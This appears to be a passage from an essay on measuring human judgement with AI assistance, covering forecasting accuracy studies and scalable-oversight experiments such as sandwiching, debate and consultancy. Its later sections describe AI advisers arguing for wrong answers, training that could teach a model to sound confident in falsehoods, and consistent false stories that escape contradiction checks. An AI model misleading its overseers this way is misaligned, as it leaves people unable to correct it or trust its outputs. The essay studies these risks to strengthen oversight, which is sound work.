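A smaller study has all three scores that the trial lacked. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had 78 people in California forecast real events in teams of three, with or without a language model. Each team answered ten of 30 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Ming sorted the people who had AI into three types by how they had worked. The Brier scores here are multiplied by 100.

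| Forecasters | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Explored the question with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Market prices | – | 3.5 |

The average for all 42 people with AI works out at about 13.6, barely better than people without it and far worse than the AI alone. Ming emphasises the nine people who explored questions with the AI and did better than any of the four models. Ming also writes that the best group matched or beat the market, although the group's 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5.

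There are good reasons not to rely on these figures. Nobody assigned people to the three types, and a group of nine could have drawn easier questions. The scores are also strangely uniform. The confidence interval for people without AI runs from 14.4 to 15.0, which implies that their scores typically differed by less than a point. Luck over ten questions should have spread them by several points. Ming notes the low variation but doesn't explain it. Ming also excluded one person for a negative Brier score, although Brier scores can't be negative, and calls the study a pilot that needs repeating.

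The study found that people with higher general cognitive ability made more accurate forecasts, but this relationship was much weaker among people with AI (a correlation of −0.10 with error) than among those without it (about −0.45). This would be important if it held up, because a forecasting score with AI may measure something different from a score without it. However, the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

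No large published trial appears to have scored people's probability forecasts before, during and after a period of AI help. Such a trial could show whether the help improved their own forecasting.

### Copying a good forecaster

Such a trial would also need a strict comparison with the AI alone, because AI now forecasts about as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Metaculus bases its points on the logarithmic score, so on a yes-or-no question, 0.26 points is about the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 60 per cent and giving it 60.2 per cent.

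The bots trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four individual professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

Results from ForecastBench are similar but more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison are old, and reports that language models haven't matched superforecasters in Good Judgment's work for clients. The company admits that its sample is small, and it has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

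Whether bots or professional forecasters are slightly more accurate hardly matters for measuring people's reasoning. If a bot forecasts about as well as a team of professionals, almost anyone can become much more accurate by copying it, without thinking about the question. An analyst who works hard and changes the AI's forecast from 85 per cent to 83 per cent will get nearly the same score as a colleague who simply copies it.

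Forecasters, including AI systems, can also copy market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market price on questions that came with one. Of the entrants with enough results to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. An entrant could have outscored nearly all of them by submitting the market price as its forecast. A study of AI help should therefore compare people's forecasts with whatever they could have copied, whether an AI's forecast, a market price or the average of other people's forecasts.

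### Substitutes for waiting

Another drawback of forecasts is the wait for the outcome. Researchers can shorten this wait in several ways, and AI help affects each differently.

Instead of waiting for the harvest, the ministry could ask short-term questions, such as whether wheat prices will fall by another 3 per cent this month. It would get many more results in a year, but short-term accuracy may not carry over to longer forecasts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) studied forecasts covering 5, 10 and 25 years. Predictability tended to decline with time, at a rate that varied, and specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. A test using only monthly questions could miss that kind of expertise.

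A coherence check tests whether a set of probabilities is consistent. If the analyst gives a 70 per cent chance that the ban will end before the harvest and a 50 per cent chance that it won't, her forecasts add up to 120 per cent, so they can't both be right. Changing them to 60 and 40 would lower the sum of her two Brier scores by 0.02 whatever happened, from 0.34 to 0.32 if the ban ended and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it didn't. A tester can therefore identify the mistake without waiting for the outcome. But coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong, and an AI can make the numbers consistent without improving the judgement behind them.

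**Agreement with experts.** *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) discusses ways to evaluate forecasters before the outcome is known, including scoring them by their squared distance from a skilled group's forecast. This can work because the avoidable part of the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)², where *q* is now the real chance of the event. If the group's forecast is close to *q*, the squared distance from it measures that part without the luck of the outcome. If the analyst gives 70 per cent and the group gives 40, her proxy score is 0.09. The method penalises anyone who correctly sees something the group has missed. If her AI has access to the group's forecast or to a market price, a good score may also reflect copying rather than good judgement.

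**Aptitude tests.** The Forecasting Proficiency Test takes an hour, and its developers report that scores on it explain 75 per cent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. According to Telling the Future's newsletter article *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the tasks that help to identify good forecasters include extending patterns, reasoning about probabilities and applying decision rules, and the test is particularly good at finding the worst forecasters. It would be a convenient way to test the ministry's analysts before and after a year with AI, provided they took it without AI. But like the critical-thinking tests, it may not be sensitive enough to detect a change in one person, and analysts who got better at handling evidence about grain might not do any better on pattern puzzles.

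### Knowledge, luck, values and explanations

A critic could say that scoring people on accuracy rewards knowledge and luck, and leaves out much of what makes an analysis good.

Luck averages out over enough questions. If accuracy were mostly luck, last year's best forecasters would be about average this year. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait, and reports that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a long tournament.

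Knowledge is harder to separate from reasoning, because an AI can make analysts more accurate by telling them a fact, such as when the last ban ended, without improving their reasoning. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving everyone the same evidence and choosing questions for which it covers most of what anyone could know. The test would then leave out finding the evidence, which is part of an analyst's job.

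The critic is right about values. Suppose the ministry can spend £10 million on grain reserves now or risk losing £30 million if the ban stays. It should buy if the chance that the ban stays is above one in three, so an accurate forecast is useful. But the £30 million figure depends on how ministers weigh hunger against money, and no outcome will show whether that weighting was right. Even the choice of accuracy score involves a judgement about which mistakes matter. In the Kickstarter study, the best human expert ranked the 30 projects better overall than a crowd of managers did, but the crowd's top five raised 85 per cent as much as the five most successful projects, compared with 50 per cent for the expert's top five.

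Accuracy scores also don't measure the quality of explanations, and a minister who reads "40 per cent" will want to know why. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, an essay on an online forum, points out that tournaments need 30 or more questions to identify the best forecasters, which leaves participants little time for each. Tournaments therefore measure fairly quick judgement, whereas an analyst may spend weeks on one report. The best forecaster is also not always the best at explaining. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* interviews two participants in a small tournament at the research organisation. One had the top accuracy score over five months, and the other wrote the best rationale in the final month.

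Forecasts can check explanations instead of replacing them. If analysts attach probabilities to their reports, the ministry can find out over several years whether the reports that raters consider well reasoned also contain more accurate forecasts. That would be the independent standard that van Gelder found missing for the intelligence community's Rating Scale. It would work best for reports that people wrote without AI. When an AI supplies both the argument and the probability, good ratings and accurate forecasts may occur together only because the AI is good at both.

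## Measures of human judgement in AI oversight research

Oversight researchers study people who have to judge what an AI has produced, whereas in most of the studies so far, people used AI to produce something of their own. For example, the ministry's AI might write the entire grain report from 4,000 pages of trade records in a language the analyst can't read, and conclude that the ban will end. She would have to accept or reject that conclusion, although she couldn't have written the report and can't check most of it.

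AI developers have the same difficulty when they train models on people's ratings. If raters can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the training rewards both. Researchers in *scalable oversight* study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Usually an AI helps people judge an answer by criticising it, showing the evidence for it or debating it with another AI.

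### How the experiments work

Experimenters need to know the correct answers to check whether judges are right, so they use questions with settled answers and choose judges who lack the expertise or information to answer them alone. In *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, the AI is better at the task than the judges but worse than experts. The judges work with the AI, and the experts only mark the results. In other experiments, the judges lack information. For example, they might have to answer a question about a story that only the AI has read.

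In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which they assign a single AI an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests whether people can judge an AI's work by assessing criticisms of criticisms of that work.

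### Accuracy, deference and the share of the gap closed

The main outcome is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Many researchers also record how long judges take and how confident they are, which they can score for calibration with the Brier score. When they have an expert score too, they can work out how much of the distance between novices and experts the help has covered:

share of the gap closed = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

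If judges get 60 per cent right unaided and 75 per cent with help, and experts get 90 per cent, the help has closed half of the 30-percentage-point gap between unaided judges and experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) similarly compares the results of non-expert and expert supervision.

Neither accuracy nor the share of the gap closed shows whether anyone judged well. Suppose the AI is right on 75 of 100 questions. One judge accepts all its answers, while another accepts 60 of the 75 right answers and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Both judge 75 answers correctly, but only the second identifies any of the AI's errors.

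| | Accepts everything | Checks each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance (AI right) | 100% | 80% |
| Correct rejection (AI wrong) | 0% | 60% |
| Accuracy when the AI is right on 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy when the AI is right on 50% | 50% | 70% |

Both judges close half the gap, but the first would approve any mistake the AI made. Researchers can detect this by reporting results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, or by making the AI wrong more often.

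*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting right advice *under-reliance*. Someone who rejects wrong advice may have already known the answer, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses the answers people gave before seeing the advice. *Relative AI-reliance* is how often people who started out wrong switched when the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Some researchers count only how often people switch to the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that this describes reliance without showing whether it was appropriate.

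### The first experiments

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of sandwiching. People chatted with an AI while answering specialised exam questions, or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to look at.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with 19 people, mostly students on New York University's debating team, who served as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories the judges hadn't read. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) took questions from the same collection but used GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters, with the most persuasive of 16 drafts chosen for each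 turn.

| Experiment | Judges | Unaided | Comparison | Method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 4 | 57% | AI alone, 66% | Chat with AI, 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, story questions | 4 | 49% | AI alone, 67% | Chat with AI, 77% |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | From a pool of 19 | Not measured | Consultancy, 74% | Debate, 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as expert | From a pool of 19 | Not measured | Consultancy, 80% | Debate, 78% |
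| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 60% | Consultancy, 78% | Debate, 88% |

Bowman's participants closed about 55 per cent of the gap on exam questions and 63 per cent on stories, based on published estimates of expert accuracy. Copying the AI's best answers would have closed 26 and 41 per cent, so the participants seem to have contributed something. But the researchers had dropped one of the five people in each group because that person did better unaided than the AI. This kept the AI "sandwiched" between the participants and the experts in accuracy, and it also removed the people the AI was least likely to help.

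In Khan's experiment, the share of the gap that debate closed depends heavily on the expert score, which the researchers didn't measure. Readers with access to the stories had earlier scored 89 per cent on a broader set of questions, and Khan and colleagues expected experts to do at least that well on the experiment's questions. Debate closed 97 per cent of the gap if experts would score 89 per cent, and 70 per cent of it if they would score 100 per cent.

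Michael's results also show that judges can often be right but poorly calibrated. Judges received a logarithmic score for the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who gave it 50 per cent with no extra rounds would have scored −1. Judges of the AI debates picked the right answer 78 per cent of the time but averaged −1.20. The penalty accounts for only about 0.2 of that average, so some judges must have been very confident in wrong answers.

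### When people with an AI did worse than the AI

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) doubted that Bowman's participants had been judging the AI's arguments. They reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people were less likely to be right after more than one exchange with the AI. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. This strategy would work only while people know things the AI doesn't. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that participants used this strategy.

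The researchers then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help less. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then talked to GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew that the AI was usually right. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but the AI alone scored 75 per cent. Participants answered correctly about 82 per cent of the time when the AI was right but only 38 per cent when it was wrong, which is worse than guessing. Half of them had read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others when the AI was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, so it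 needs repeating.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right three-quarters of the time, and spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up when checking its answer. The group with the lists got 73 per cent of questions right, and the group without them got 74 per cent. The lists may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions would help a novice.

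The online research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People who already believed the AI may have taken any support for one of its claims as support for its conclusion.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others scored only 50 and 58. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers lowered anyone's score, but there is no sign that they helped.

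### Debates about contested claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already had opinions on the topic, unlike judges of a debate about an unfamiliar story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks, after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultation with one copy.

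| | Before | After | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.335 |

The advantage of debate was 15 points among people with mainstream views and about 5 points among sceptics, where it could be due to chance. Brier scores after a debate were only slightly better than the 0.25 that a person would get by always answering 50 per cent, and after a consultation they were much worse.

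In consultancy, 75 per cent of judges who started out wrong switched when the adviser was right, but only 49 per cent of those who started out right kept their answer when the adviser was wrong. Judges evidently responded to whether the adviser was right, but a wrong adviser still persuaded about half of those who started out right to give up their answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. About half the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy on specific questions from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after).

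This is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. Judges of the debates started below 50 per cent, so a debate that only confused them into guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 had a consultant. With groups that small, the final 9-point difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

Combining judges' verdicts helped more. When the researchers pooled them, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

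*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their first answer, language models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. People resisted falsehoods better when they were already confident of the truth. But they gave only 21 per cent of their first answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those were wrong. If resistance depends on knowing the answer beforehand, judges will be least able to resist falsehoods on questions they can't answer themselves, which is where oversight most needs them to.

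Debate's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. A consultant that is wrong half the time is a deliberately harsh test, which Michael and colleagues defend as a worst case. An AI that chooses its own answer will usually be right more often, so judges who simply trust it are hard to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any oversight method had outperformed judges who consulted a leading model that chose its own answers. Both comparisons are useful, because the first tests whether judges can catch a misleading AI and the second tests whether the method improves on ordinary use of AI.

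### Evidence without the AI's verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a form of help that avoided over-reliance, at least for a while. Working at Google DeepMind, they had people check the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, and individual people on 75.1 per cent. But people were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the researchers had people judge only those.

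They then tested nine kinds of AI help on these sentences, using separate groups of people. Showing the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised accuracy when the AI was right, from 71 per cent to as much as 86, but lowered it when the AI was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI was right, and did not lower it when the AI was wrong (64.0 per cent, compared with 61.5 unaided). A one-round debate made no significant difference in either case. These results support a warning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer.

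When people given the evidence judged the 280 sentences and the AI judged the rest, accuracy over the whole set was 91.3 per cent. This was higher than the AI's accuracy alone, and higher than the 89.3 per cent reached when people judged the 280 without help. However, the unaided ratings came from an earlier round, when the raters had less practice. In a later round, unaided raters brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 per cent, so practice may explain much of the difference. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Results from testing AI help on beginners may therefore not hold for experienced raters.

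### Experts judging AI critics

Critiques have had mixed results too. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises other models' output, outperformed individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than the model alone.

Expertise doesn't remove the problem, because few experts know every part of a paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist could confirm a criticism about an earlier paper because they had written it. Another accepted three criticisms of a single paper, commenting each time that they were no expert in the procedure but the critique "seems reasonable". All four acceptances would count equally in a tally, and only the comments show that the last three are weak evidence that the AI was right.

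### What judges' reasons added

On two-choice questions, many correct verdicts are lucky guesses. Suppose a judge either knows which answer is right or guesses at random, and gets 70 per cent of the questions right. The judge knew the answer to 40 per cent of the questions and guessed correctly on another 30 per cent, so three in seven correct verdicts were guesses.

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 verdicts that were right although the AI had originally been wrong. They read the conversations and the judges' notes to find out how often the judge had seen through the wrong answer. This had happened in only 40 cases, a little over half, where the judge had caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. Six judges had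 learned nothing useful, and most of the other six had clicked the wrong button.

Studying the reasons for a verdict can also show what to fix. Michael and colleagues classified the causes of wrong verdicts, allowing more than one cause for each. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38 per cent, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped after one round. Better debaters would help with the first problem, and better training of judges or a minimum number of rounds would help with the other two. Khan and colleagues read judges' explanations for the same purpose, and also used their quality to choose 21 judges from 30 candidates. The 88 per cent accuracy they reported may therefore be higher than untrained judges would achieve.

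In Recchia's first experiment, general reasoning tests were a poor substitute for measuring judges' accuracy directly. Accuracy correlated only weakly with scores on numeracy (0.25) and syllogisms (0.15), and was not detectably related to scores on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test.

Judges' confidence was more useful. In one version of Khan's debates, judges were at least 75 per cent confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. In Carro's experiment, accuracy was 61 per cent overall and 75 per cent for the most confident 28 per cent of verdicts. A developer could use only the confident verdicts, but a quarter of those in Carro's experiment would still be wrong.

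Hardly anyone has tested whether judging with help improves later unaided judgement. Carro and colleagues came closest. They had some judges read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before and 58.4 per cent after, a difference that could be due to chance. Jain's raters got better at working unaided, from 75 to 83 per cent between the first and last rounds. But they came from a pool in which only some had worked with the assistant, and the researchers didn't compare those who had with those who hadn't, so the improvement may have come from practice alone.

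### Whether correct verdicts are enough

Some researchers would say that judges' reasoning doesn't matter if their verdicts are right. Training an AI on people's judgements requires only a label for each answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a source of training rewards, with AI judges. The case for debate doesn't require judges to understand the subject either. If honest debaters reliably win, a judge who merely notices that one side couldn't answer an objection will still reward the truth. Written reasons take time, and judges may make them up after deciding. Someone also has to score them, and scorers disagree.

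This argument is good for questions like those in the test, with the same AI and enough wrong answers to show when judges defer to it. It is much weaker for a more capable AI, because judges' accuracy may depend on a weakness which that AI lacks. Michael's judges were right 87 per cent of the time when GPT-4 argued alone for a wrong answer, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. They were right only 60 per cent of the time when people argued for wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't expose an AI whose false story is consistent.

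Training makes this more pressing because it rewards whatever convinces the judge. If judges reject wrong answers because they sound hesitant, the AI will learn to sound sure. Khan and colleagues saw something similar with AI judges, which became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, although they became more accurate as debaters did. We can therefore measure how well a method works now from verdicts alone, but to predict whether it will keep working, we need some knowledge of how judges reach them.

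### Questions without an answer key

The experiments' answer keys aren't perfect. Michael's debaters thought the official answer was fully open to dispute in 10 per cent of cases and wrong in another 3 per cent. The questions oversight researchers care about most may have no answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is scheming. Experts may disagree about this. Dividing a large question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge the smaller ones more reliably.

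The measures from earlier sections could help here, though the experiments above didn't test them for this purpose.

A rubric could score a judge's written reasons, for instance on whether the judge identifies the claim the dispute depends on and states a level of confidence that fits the evidence. This would have separated the scientist who knew the earlier paper from the one who found three criticisms reasonable. But raters who can't assess the AI's argument may not be able to assess the judge's reasons either, and may reward polished writing instead. The judge would also have to write the reasons without AI.

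An argument map of the AI's case would let several people each check one link. In the grain example, a translator could check the contents of the trade records while an economist checked whether the prices in them support the conclusion. The ministry could then see which links people disagreed about. But if an AI drew the map, it might leave out evidence against its own conclusion.

When researchers don't yet have the correct answer, they can ask people for forecasts and check them later. For example, an analyst who accepts an AI's claim that exporters are already booking ships should expect port traffic to rise within a month, and can say how likely that is. This would work for claims whose consequences people can soon observe, but not for a claim that an AI would behave well in a situation that hasn't yet occurred.

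The ministry could also create a partial answer key by planting errors in some of the AI's reports. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a similar test, in which testers vary whether the AI's advice is better or worse than the person's own answer. Judges who miss an obvious planted error are probably deferring to the AI, but judges who catch every planted error may still miss the AI's own mistakes, which could be subtler than any the ministry knows how to plant.
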